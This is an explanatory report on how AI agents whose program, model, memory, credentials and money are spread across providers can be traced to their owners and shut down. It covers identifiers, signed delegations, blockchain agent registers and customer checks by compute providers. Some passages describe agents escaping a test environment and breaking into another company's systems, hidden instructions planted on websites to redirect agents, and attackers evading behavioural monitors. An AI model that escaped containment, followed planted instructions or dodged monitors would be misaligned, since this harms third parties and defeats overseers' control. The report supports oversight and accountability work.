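# Attribution and shutdown of AI agents spread across many compute providers

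## The parts of an AI agent and where they can run

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little human involvement. While a chatbot writes text for somebody to read, an agent can, for example, make phone calls or buy goods online (Chan, Wei and colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, 2025). An agent is an assembly of parts rather than a single program on a single computer, and the parts often belong to different firms.

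When an AI agent does harm, someone has to find out whose agent it was, and someone has to be able to stop it. Both tasks are fairly easy if one company owns every part of the agent and keeps them all in one building. They get harder as the parts spread over several companies and countries, which is ordinary commercial practice. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial-compliance system with two agents, one that summarises employee records and one that fetches documents. The business that uses the system wrote the control code, the model comes from an outside firm, both agents run on a cloud company's machines, and the document-fetching agent also calls a fraud-scoring service. According to the paper, such components are "rarely co-located or controlled by a single party".

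### What an agent is made of

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights are published and cannot be recalled. Current examples are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, all from Chinese companies. An agent that loses its model can often switch to another within minutes, because much of the surrounding software works with many models. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a test of agent software, used the same pool of proprietary and open-weight models for every agent program. The replacement model may do the job worse or differently.

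The agent program, which engineers call the harness, is ordinary software that surrounds the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it by two jobs: turning the model's output into actions, and keeping track of the task between calls to the model. The legal scholar Oren Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a model asked to send an e-mail produces only a request, and the e-mail goes out only if the program with access to the mail account acts on it. Losing the server that runs the harness is a minor setback, because anyone with a copy of the code can start it on another server.

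Memory is harder to replace. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language model on its own as stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the program supplies it again. The notes, files and history from which an agent resumes its work must therefore be stored outside the model. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) distinguishes three places to keep them: a managed cloud service, a server that the user runs, and the local machine. After a crash, an agent with a saved record can resume from the last recorded step. *StateM* (2026), which describes one such recovery system, states that anything the program did not save is lost. Lost memory can also be restored from a backup in another country, but an outsider will usually not know whether one exists.

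Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let the program use an account or a service. Without them, the model can still produce requests, but services that check credentials will refuse those requests. The agent's owner can often get new credentials in minutes. If the service that issued them refuses to issue more, the program cannot use that account, though a rival service may meet the same need.

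An agent also needs money, since its machines and model calls cost something every hour. It has no legal identity with which to open a bank account, so *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a study of agents that would support themselves, expects such agents to pay in cryptocurrency. Some sellers of model access, including OpenRouter, already accept it. Anyone with a crypto wallet's secret key can spend its funds, and if every copy of the key is lost, the funds are lost too. An agent with an empty wallet keeps running until its prepaid credit runs out, and anybody can top the wallet up. A wallet lets an agent pay without asking a human, but the people who run its servers or its model can still switch it off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, is therefore right to reject the claim, often made by promoters, that such wallets make agents autonomous.

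In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) argue that an agent's identity record, memory and own code make it the same agent after a change, while the model, the off-the-shelf software that calls the model, and the host machine are replaceable. An agent built with their system, Enoch, kept its identity, memory and old task numbers through a change of host, a switch from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and a move to a different chat application. In a later trial, a task moved from Codex to another system, Muse, and back, succeeding on the first attempt all five times. These tests show that neither the model nor the machine has to be a lasting part of the agent. However, the moves were planned, the agent was cooperative, and its builders supervised the Muse trials, so the tests don't show how well an agent would survive losing its host without warning.

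Some effects of an agent's actions, such as an order it has placed, outlast even its memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of what long-running agents store, has a separate category for "external commitments" such as payments, messages and changed database rows, which the agent no longer fully controls once it has made them.

### Who supplies the machines

A compute provider is anyone who rents out or lends the machines on which an agent's model or program runs. The largest are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They typically charge by the hour for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), most estimates put roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity in the United States, with a substantial share of the rest in China.

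Below them are smaller firms, known in the trade as neoclouds, that do little except rent out GPUs. Analysys Mason's *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* profiles CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, among others. Some neoclouds started out mining cryptocurrency and turned to AI when that market cooled, according to Verdict. Analysys Mason also lists Vast.ai, which it notes is technically a marketplace. A marketplace connects customers to machines owned by others, so there are two parties to ask about any job, the marketplace and the machine's owner.

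Many customers send text to a model company's interface and pay for the answer instead of renting a machine. The company that trained a proprietary model often runs it too. The host of an open-weight model may be a firm like Together or Fireworks, whose business *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) describes as serving published models from rented GPUs. Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026) that the developer who trains a model is generally neither the party that serves it nor the person who uses it, and that rules that bind only one of them will not cover the others.

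An agent can also run on a network of machines with many owners. Some of these networks rely on goodwill. *GPUnion* (2025) describes one for a university campus, where each owner can join, leave or end the running work at any moment with a local kill switch. Other networks pay the owners of idle processors in crypto tokens, and *Ratio1* (2025) lists platforms such as Golem, Render and Bittensor. An attacker can also hijack devices without their owners' consent. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) discusses smart ovens and television boxes as possible hosts. Finally, a person can run a small enough model on a home computer, with no provider between the user and the model.

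### Split agents, replicas and divided models

People use the word "distributed" for three different situations, and a measure that works in one can be useless in another.

A split agent is a single agent whose parts are hosted by different providers. One company may host the program and another the memory, but the agent has one history and one task.

Replicas are working copies of an agent, each with its own running model and program. They can be hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical phone assistant that offers to speed up a home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and brings in a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because some of these systems had been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and no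 company will accept responsibility for the agent that approved the connection. It is unclear whether the house had one agent, eighteen, or some other number. Labels alone do not settle the count because, as Zhao and Zhao point out, if someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies carry the same identifier.

A single running model can also be split across machines. A large model consists of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before, so different machines can hold different layers and pass the intermediate results along. No machine then contains the whole model, even if there is only one agent and one running model. This is routine within a single data centre, but it raises new problems when the machines have different owners.

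Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* states that "there's no single plug to pull," which holds for all three situations, for different reasons. A split agent runs in several places, and its owner may be able to replace any part that is shut down. Replicas each have to be shut down separately. A divided model stops if one machine is missing, unless a spare holds the same layers. The three situations can also combine, since a hundred replicas could all call one divided model. Inspecting the hardware doesn't distinguish them, because one chip can process requests from several agents in the same batch, as Chan and colleagues observe, and a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world.

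### Tracing an action to people

Attribution means linking an action to the agent that took it, and linking that agent to the people answerable for it, such as the deployer, who set it running, and the principal, on whose behalf it acts. Either link can be established without the other. A log may show beyond doubt that a certain program on a certain server sent an order, even though the name on the server's rental contract is false. Or a company may be known to run forty identical purchasing agents when nobody can show that any of them sent the order.

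Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding" to connect agents with people. This means checking the legal identity of a person or company, then tying that identity to the agent or to its actions. They compare it to licence plates and vehicle registries. An intermediary could keep the name private and disclose it only to those with a right to ask. It may have to keep several names, because the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and the corporation that employs them could each bear some responsibility.

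Arbel and colleagues call the tie to a human principal "thin" identity. They also want "thick" identity, which means sorting AI systems into lasting units with goals of their own, so that the law can penalise them directly. Other legal scholars, such as Jack Balkin, think the law need only settle rights and duties among human beings. Even on Balkin's view, agents need to be told apart, because otherwise the law may hold one agent's owner responsible for what another agent did.

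Defenders can stop an agent before they know where it came from. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. Perez recounts that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

### Pausing, shutting down and preventing a restart

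"Stopping" an agent can mean at least three things, including pausing it and shutting it down. Pausing an agent means suspending it with its state intact, so it can resume from the same point once some condition is met; *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines the term in roughly this way. Shutting it down means ending the running process. The code, memory and keys may all still exist, in which case restarting the agent takes one command.

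Making a restart impossible requires much more. In *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend themselves, an operator "retires" an agent by removing its body and its permissions, after which nothing can run as that agent again. Deleting its memory is a separate, later step. This works because one system controls everything. With a split agent, somebody would have to find every copy of the code, the memory and the keys, and if the model is open-weight, trying to track down the weights is pointless. Revoking permissions is often more practical than finding every copy. Zhao and Zhao concede that their safeguards cannot restrain a detached copy with working credentials, so the service that accepts those credentials has to revoke them.

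The memory that would let an agent restart may also be the best evidence of what it did and for whom, so an investigator may want to preserve the same data that an emergency responder wants to wipe.

### The example agent

The agent, company, order and loss described here are fictitious, but a business could plausibly choose each of the arrangements. This report uses the agent as its test case from here on.

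A company registered in Delaware uses an agent to buy machine parts. It is both the deployer and the principal. It did not train the model, and the model's developer has never heard of the company.

| Part | Where it is | In whose hands |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Germany | A firm that rents out servers |
| Model (open-weight) | Several countries | Owners of machines in a paid network |
| Memory | Singapore | A storage company |
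| Credentials | On the German server, with the program | The company, until the services that issued them revoke them |
| Money | A crypto wallet | Whoever has the key; no bank or exchange is involved |

The agent orders a large batch of custom-made parts from a manufacturer in Brazil. The Delaware company does not need the parts and will not pay for them, but the manufacturer has already bought the steel and started cutting it by the time anyone notices. The cause could be a mistake by the model, a false note in the memory or a fault in the program. The agent is still running and may place another order.

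The manufacturer has an order, an email address and perhaps the IP address of a server in Germany. Attribution depends on whether it can trace these to the agent, and the agent to a name in Delaware. It also matters whether the server firm ever checked who its customer was, and whether the machine owners in the network have any record of what they helped to compute. Shutdown depends on how soon the same program could be running elsewhere, with the same memory and wallet, if the server firm stopped it, and on whose order the storage company in Singapore would have to obey. Who pays for the steel is a separate question.

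## What agent identifiers label and how they are checked

The manufacturer in Brazil may know the IP address that the order came from, but an IP address is a poor way to identify an agent because it can change and several users can share it, as Chan and colleagues note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. An agent identifier is a label that somebody attaches to an agent or its actions so that others can look it up or check it. Whether an identifier would have helped the manufacturer depends mainly on what the identifier labelled.

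### What an identifier can label

An identifier could label the model. The usual method is a hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file even slightly. For the example agent, a hash of the weights would show which open-weight model wrote the order but little else, since everyone who downloads that model gets the same hash. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, call it a "partial identifier" for this reason. The hash is also easy to change, because anyone can modify an open-weight model without the developer's oversight (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*), and the modified weights have a new hash.

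An identifier could instead label a running instance. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as roughly one user's continuous session with an AI system. It suggests an identifier with one part shared by every instance of the system and another unique to each instance. This suits a chat window, but it is less clear how to label a purchasing agent that runs for months and resumes from notes stored in Singapore, and the 2024 definition leaves out memory. The 2025 infrastructure paper counts memory and tools as part of the instance.

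The label could also identify a cryptographic key, a secret number that a program can use to sign messages. Or it could be the name or registration number of the principal, here the Delaware company.

| Label | The agent switches model | Somebody copies the agent | The program moves to another server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Changes | Same for both copies | Stays the same |
| Instance identifier | The half for the system changes | The copy should get a new one, linked to the old, if the issuer notices the copying | Stays the same if the issuer treats the move as a reload |
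| Key | Stays the same | Both copies can sign with it | Stays the same if the key moves too |
| Principal's name | Stays the same | Same for both copies | Stays the same |

The manufacturer needs the principal's name so that it can be paid for its steel. If the Delaware company ran forty copies of the agent and one was faulty, it would need an instance identifier to find that copy. A hash could help, for example, to warn everyone who uses a model with a known defect. Keys have a special role because the other labels are only text that anyone can paste into an order.

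### The proposals of Chan and colleagues

Much of the thinking about agent identifiers comes from three papers by overlapping teams led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The earliest, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), proposes that an identifier should show whether an AI agent took part in an interaction and, in more specific versions, which agent it was. A request to an online service could carry the identifier in a header, a line of data sent with the request. An image would need a watermark, which a hostile user can often remove. Chan and colleagues think purchases and other significant actions deserve a label more than routine output does.

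An identifier is more useful if it leads to further information, and the same paper calls this information an agent card. The example agent's card might list the open-weight model and its test results, the tools the agent can use, its permission to buy machine parts, and the companies in Delaware and Germany. Suppose a regulator hears from several people about an agent running a financial scam. If the transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can match it to the card and ask whoever operates the agent to investigate or shut it down. (Google's Agent2Agent protocol also uses "agent cards", but those mainly advertise an agent's skills to other agents.)

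In *IDs for AI Systems*, the issuer is the company that runs an AI system for its users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with three items: a description of the system, a database of its past incidents, and links to any instances that created the identified instance or were created by it. The website or person dealing with the agent would receive the ID directly, while auditors and regulators could get it later from records. The issuer could hide some fields from some readers; a user's name, for instance, might be visible only to the authorities.

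The 2025 paper also describes how an ID might help to stop an agent. In its example, a user's shopping assistant malfunctions and starts to spam forums and overload websites. Each site can already revoke the assistant's access token, but that doesn't protect the other sites, and no site can tell that the others have the same problem. With a shared ID, the company running the assistant would get several complaints about one instance and could shut down only that instance. The paper compares this to process numbers in an operating system, which let an administrator end one program without turning off the computer.

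Chan and colleagues' other main example involves tracing. An agent creates sub-agents, hosted by different companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and the police follow the links between IDs back to the original agent and its user. Both examples are hypothetical, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could probably trace the calls through IP addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time. A user could also break the link between two instances by copying the text of one session into another by hand.

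The infrastructure paper adds certification, in which an issuer makes statements about an agent that others can verify and the issuer can withdraw. A certificate might state which tools an agent can use or how often a human reviews its actions. Chan and colleagues cite the discouraging precedent of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Untrustworthy sites have more to gain from a certificate, and a 2009 study by Edelman found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones.

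This scheme doesn't cover the example agent, because no company runs it as a service. The Delaware company operates the program itself, and the model runs on a network of strangers' machines. *IDs for AI Systems* leaves such agents to future work, but suggests copying Let's Encrypt, a service that automatically gives websites the certificates they need for encrypted connections. An equivalent for agents would be cheap and quick, but a Let's Encrypt certificate only shows that the applicant controls a web address. The manufacturer would learn just as little about who was behind the order from an agent certificate issued the same way.

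### How a signed identifier works

Suppose the Delaware company does want its agent to be identifiable. It generates a pair of keys for the agent, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. An issuer whom others trust then checks the company's legal identity and signs a statement, called a credential, that this public key belongs to an agent of this company. If the company signed the statement itself, others couldn't tell it from one signed by an impostor.

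When the agent places an order, its program computes a signature from the text of the order and the private key. The model has no part in this and doesn't need access to the key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the order has changed. Signing the order is important because if the program used the key only to log in to the manufacturer's website, the manufacturer could later prove that the agent had visited, but would have only its own records to show what the agent had ordered.

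The manufacturer now has several things to check. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues list four conditions for relying on an ID:

- Nobody altered the ID on its way to the recipient. An encrypted connection deals with this.
- The ID comes from the issuer it names. The issuer's signature shows this.
- The ID belongs to the agent that sent the message. Otherwise an attacker could attach a genuine ID to a different agent. A signature that covers both the ID and the message helps here.
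- The recipient trusts the issuer. Cryptography cannot help with this one.

A valid signature still doesn't show that the agent had permission to buy anything. The company grants that permission by signing a delegation, which specifies the agent's key, what the agent may do and for how long. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives a sample delegation from a system run by Kroehl's company, MolTrust. The sample lets an agent place orders at one online shop but keeps it out of the shop's administration pages. The agent may spend up to 250,000 USDC (a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar) per transaction, at most 20 times an hour, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Zurich time. It may not pass its authority on to another agent. The delegation expires after three months and includes a web address where a seller can check whether the issuer has revoked it.

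If the order for unwanted parts had exceeded limits like these, the check would have failed before anyone bought steel. A mistaken order within the limits would still have passed, because the signature would be valid whatever had caused the mistake. Kroehl's sample limits are also looser than they look, since twenty purchases an hour for twelve hours, at 250,000 dollars each, comes to 60 million dollars a day.

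If something goes wrong before the delegation expires, the company can revoke it by adding it to a public list of withdrawn credentials. This only works if recipients check the list. In Kroehl's design, a recipient who cannot reach the list treats the credential as invalid. This is safe, but an outage at the registry, which one organisation currently runs, can also block honest agents.

Revocation also takes time. Ramil and colleagues work through an example in which a trading bot submits a 50,000-dollar trade on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and update in batches called blocks. Trades above 10,000 dollars must wait 64 blocks, about 13 minutes. The bot's owner, Alice, revokes its authority five blocks into the wait. The revocation becomes final about 20 blocks later, before the wait ends, so the trade fails. Alice therefore has about 44 blocks, just under nine minutes,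 to notice the problem and revoke the bot's authority. A human who checks on the bot twice a day would usually notice too late.

The manufacturer is in a worse position than Alice because software can't hold back the cutting of steel as it can a ledger entry. Revoking the example agent's authority would keep suppliers who check it from accepting further orders. It would not undo the first order or stop the agent from running and placing orders with suppliers who don't check.

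### Identifiers without a central issuer

An agent can also have an identifier that no company or government issued. One such format is the decentralized identifier (DID), standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium, which the holder derives from a public key. Looking up a DID returns a short document with the holder's public keys and contact addresses, and the holder proves control of the DID by signing a new message chosen by the other party. Ramil and colleagues argue that email addresses and similar labels don't suit agents well, because they depend on a provider that everybody trusts, while people quickly copy and retire agents across platforms that don't trust one another.

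If the same DID key signed orders in March and June, that is good evidence that the same party was probably responsible for both, unless someone stole the key. But it is not evidence of who that party is. Anyone can create DIDs in bulk at almost no cost, and the owner listed in an agent's record may be just another DID.

The most prominent attempt to build a public register of agents on this kind of foundation is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and the registers went live on Ethereum in January 2026. The standard defines three registers, which record agents' identities, feedback from customers, and independent checks on agents' work. Each identity is a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and how to contact it.

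The token's owner is recorded as a crypto wallet. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, whoever owns the token owns the agent and can transfer it to somebody else. If the example agent had such a token, the Delaware company could sell it to a stranger, and the agent's number would stay the same while the people answerable for it changed. The ledger would permanently record the sale, which would help an investigator, but only as a transfer between wallets, so the manufacturer would still have to find out whose wallet received the token.

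A developer commenting on the Ethereum forum's thread about *ERC-8004* objected that what an agent signs does not include its model, although a different model can make the agent behave very differently. According to its own text, the standard can show that a description belongs to an agent, but not that the advertised abilities work or are harmless.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every agent registration on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found more than 170,000 agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file and at least one working address. Most of the rest were placeholders. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of the agents, and a single transaction could register as many as 182.

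The feedback was even worse. The rules forbid owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open a second wallet and rate from there. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as fake or coordinated accounts. Removing those reviewers' feedback would have left 86.8% of rated agents on Base and 15.8% on Ethereum with no valid ratings. The median cost of manipulating a reputation was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. Nobody had yet deployed the register of independent checks, which the standard's designers intended for higher-stakes transactions. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer payments between agents, concludes that an agent that pays others based on such scores can lose any amount, because the scores don't limit the loss.

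These figures cover the first three and a half months of a new system, and early registers often attract speculators. Still, they show that a counterparty learns almost nothing from an identifier that anyone can obtain very cheaply.

### Checking the model as well as the key

A key stays the same when the model behind it changes. This makes upgrades convenient, but it also lets a dishonest owner build up a good record with a careful model and then switch to a reckless one. Ramil and colleagues proposed the ABCD framework as a remedy in October 2026. It is named after its four kinds of evidence: algorithmic (a hash of the weights), behavioural (measurements of how the agent acts), cryptographic (a DID and its key) and delegation (a signed link to a human owner).

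Swapping an agent's model changes the hash, but a counterparty cannot compute the hash because it never sees the weights. It sees only a string that the owner registered earlier, which may not match the model running now. The framework therefore compares the agent's behaviour with its past behaviour. In the worked example, Alice's trading bot usually responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the system tolerates a departure of three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. When the response time rises to 280 milliseconds, the system alerts Alice that the model may have changed.

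Ramil and colleagues prove that their system detects a swapped model, but the proof assumes that the swap moves at least one monitored measurement beyond its tolerance. A careful attacker will try to keep every measurement within tolerance, and Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover an attacker who succeeds. Monitoring more measurements makes evasion harder but creates more chances for false alarms, since slow responses, for example, can have many innocent causes.

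The example agent would be hard to check because its model runs on machines with many owners. Response times would vary with whichever machines were available, so the tolerance would have to be wide. A planned change of model would look the same as a malicious one unless the company registered the new hash first. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove what code it runs, would give more direct evidence, but Ramil and colleagues leave such hardware out so that the framework can run on ordinary machines. Their paper offers proofs and a constructed example rather than a trial, so it gives no error rates for real agents.

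The framework also relies on registration fees, which Ramil and colleagues expect to make mass registration "prohibitively expensive". However, thousands of placeholder agents appeared on Ethereum on ERC-8004's first day, which suggests otherwise.

Its delegation evidence is more useful for attribution because it ties the agent to an owner's key. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that if the owner is pseudonymous, the system can show which owner is liable but cannot make that owner pay, beyond any money locked up in advance. The manufacturer in Brazil would have mathematically sound evidence against the holder of a key, but could not identify a defendant unless somebody had checked the owner's legal identity at some point.

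### Standards and law

The official work closest to a general standard is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for a project on agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would look for ways to trace an action first to the agent's own identity and then to the human who delegated the permission. Kroehl describes the problem it addresses as organisations commonly running agents under generic service accounts, with no identity or controls of their own.

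The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November. Between the paper's publication and that session, NIST published two blog posts on the subject, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Design tenets are an early stage of standards work, so a company that wanted to comply with a NIST agent-identity standard in late 2026 would have had principles and a project to follow, but no finished specification.

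NIST intends to adapt existing protocols instead of inventing new ones. The main candidates are OAuth, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and OpenID Connect, from the OpenID Foundation. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password, and OpenID Connect lets people use one account to sign in to many websites. Both are widely used, which is a large advantage. But as Chan and colleagues observe in the infrastructure paper, an OAuth token belongs to one service, so it cannot be used to link an agent's behaviour across companies, or to link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Ramil and colleagues suggest that a person sign in by ordinary means, then use newer OpenID specifications for portable credentials to issue a signed delegation to the agent.

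Microsoft's Entra Agent ID covers agents within a single organisation, as Kroehl notes. Google's Agent2Agent protocol governs how agents communicate with each other, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol governs how they communicate with tools. Neither specifies whom to trust. Coinbase's x402 lets a program pay for an online service as part of requesting it. The payment shows only which wallet paid, the same limited information that an ERC-8004 token gives.

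Legal duties cover even less. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act concerns telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that a person can know this and still not know which system it is. Singapore went further in January 2026 with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. By Kroehl's account, it calls for every agent to have a verifiable digital identity and a record of whose authority it acted under. That is close to what the manufacturer needs, but the framework is not a statute, and only the example agent's memory is stored in Singapore.

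### Will counterparties insist on identifiers?

Where no law requires identifiers, the argument for expecting them is that banks, shops and websites will refuse to deal with unidentified agents, so anyone who wants a useful agent will get an identifier for it. Encrypted web connections are an encouraging precedent. Nearly every website adopted them once browsers began to warn users about sites without them, even though no central authority required it.

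Before a business can ask an agent for an identifier, it must be able to tell that it is dealing with an agent, and often it cannot. An agent can send an email or fill in a web form much as a human would, and the puzzles that websites use to screen out software have become unreliable. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that visitors who fail such a puzzle should have to show an ID, as an interim measure until there are better ways to prove that someone is human. Requiring identification from all software would cover agents, but also many ordinary programs that have no identifier to show. A business could instead require every customer, human or not, to identify themselves, which would work but would also burden the humans.

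The business must also be willing to lose the sale. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) contrasts banks with decentralized finance, where programs on a blockchain replace the bank. Before an agent can use a bank, someone has to open an account and pass identity and money-laundering checks. In decentralized finance, the agent needs only a wallet. Kroehl mentions an online marketplace that reports 69,000 bots, 165 million transactions and 50 million dollars in volume, with no shared system of trust among the participants. The average transaction there is about 30 cents, so being cheated occasionally costs less than checking anybody's identity.

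Chan and colleagues, who support agent IDs, recommend that agents without them keep their access to services, perhaps with a limit on requests. They would require IDs only for large payments and for services that let agents contact people. This is sensible given how immature the technology is, but a request limit gives an agent that places one large order a week little reason to carry an ID.

Refusals also need to be hard to get around. An agent that one supplier turns away can try another, or its owner can place the order by hand. Somebody with an acceptable identifier can also lend it to the agent or buy the goods on its behalf. Browsers had an unusual advantage because a few companies made the software that nearly everyone used to reach the web. A parts manufacturer that takes orders by email has no such software between itself and its customers. A large marketplace or payment company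 could enforce refusals for the trade that passes through it.

Finally, the identifier has to be traceable to a person or organization. A business that asks for an identifier and accepts an ERC-8004 token learns only a wallet address. Businesses that can be sued or fined over a transaction have reason to ask for more, and most of them already check who their customers are.

The argument is persuasive for banks, telephone companies and large platforms, which can enforce a requirement and have something to lose. It is much weaker for the many smaller businesses and for trade paid for in cryptocurrency. The example agent pays from a wallet and buys from a manufacturer that accepts emailed orders, so the Delaware company would have little reason to label it in its ordinary business.

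### Stolen keys, privacy and targeting

If identifiers become common, thieves will want them. The example agent's credentials are stored on the German server with its program, so anyone who broke into the server could copy the private key and sign orders as the agent. The manufacturer would see a valid signature and blame the Delaware company. Chan and colleagues worry that people will rely on IDs so heavily that innocent users face accusations they lack the expertise to rebut. They recommend that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive, and that everyone who can see an ID be told when it has been compromised.

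Good security practice reduces the risk. Keys can expire quickly, delegations can be narrow, and the program can keep the key in separate hardware that signs messages without revealing it. In September 2026 NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the temporary passes that software uses in place of passwords. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines were produced with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. They are for federal agencies and cloud providers, and address a problem that long predates AI agents. Even with these measures, a signature remains ambiguous. Ramil and colleagues claim that an owner cannot later deny the link to an agent, which is right because the owner signed that link. But the owner can still deny involvement in a particular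 order and claim that someone stole the agent's key, and settling that dispute takes evidence from the server.

Privacy is a more basic objection. An agent that books somebody's travel, reads their mail and does their shopping leaves records that describe that person, so Chan and colleagues warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that information about agents may amount to information about their users. A persistent identifier links those records across services, much as advertising cookies do. A government could compel the company that holds the users' names to hand them over, and a thief could steal them.

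The usual reply is to leave the name with an intermediary, as in identity binding, so that the manufacturer would see only a code. Businesses could also request only the information they need. For example, a seller may need proof that an agent is authorized to spend a certain sum, and cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs can establish this without disclosing the rest of the credential. These measures help, but they depend on the intermediary behaving well, and a name cannot be made secret again once disclosed.

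A known identifier also makes an agent easier to attack. In the infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues describe an attacker who learns from leaked records which websites an agent visits often and plants hidden instructions there to make the agent transfer money or reveal information. Sellers can exploit an agent more subtly. If the example agent's delegation lists its spending limit, a supplier who reads it knows before negotiating the most that the agent can pay.

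One defence is to give the agent a different identifier for every counterparty, which DIDs make easy. Attackers and advertisers could then no longer follow the agent from site to site. But a group of suppliers also couldn't work out whether their bad orders all came from the same agent, unless an intermediary kept a list of which identifiers belonged together.

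## Customer checks by compute providers

An identifier can be traced to a person only if someone has checked who that person is. Compute providers are well placed to do this because every agent has to run somewhere, even one whose owner would never register it. The proposals for these checks largely copy the customer checks that banks have done for decades.

### What banks do

When a company opens a US bank account, the bank must identify the company and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank also assesses the customer's risk and investigates riskier customers more thoroughly. It then monitors the account and reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Banks call this process know-your-customer, or KYC.

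The law achieved little until regulators enforced it. Egan and Heim recount in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that few banks filed the required reports between 1972 and 1985. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, both reporting and evasion rose sharply. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money across several days or accounts. This practice, called structuring, is now itself a crime.

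Banks' customer checks are also expensive. Financial firms spent an estimated $274 billion worldwide on financial-crime compliance in 2022. The checks also depend on international cooperation. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and lists the countries that fail to apply them. The US government is still adding to the rules. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Directing Federal Financial Regulators to Address Risks* (2026) describes a May 2026 order to strengthen customer identification at banks, prompted by concerns about customers' immigration status.

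### The proposal to check users of compute

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require similar checks from compute providers. In 2023, US cloud companies were not legally required to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. A Chinese company that could not legally buy the chips could therefore use them over the internet, and the government had no reliable way to see who was training the most powerful models.

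Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a threshold, measured in the total number of calculations in a customer's project. They suggested starting at the amount needed to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of projects would have reached the threshold. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can work out the total from their invoices, without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested warning customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

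The check would resemble a bank's. A company would give the provider its proof of incorporation, a list of its directors, the home addresses and government identity numbers of its beneficial owners, and a general description of what it wanted the chips for. The provider would verify the details against government registries and keep records. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer fitted a "high-risk" profile, for example because it was on a US trade blacklist, could not explain where its money came from, or asked for far more compute than leading models normally need.

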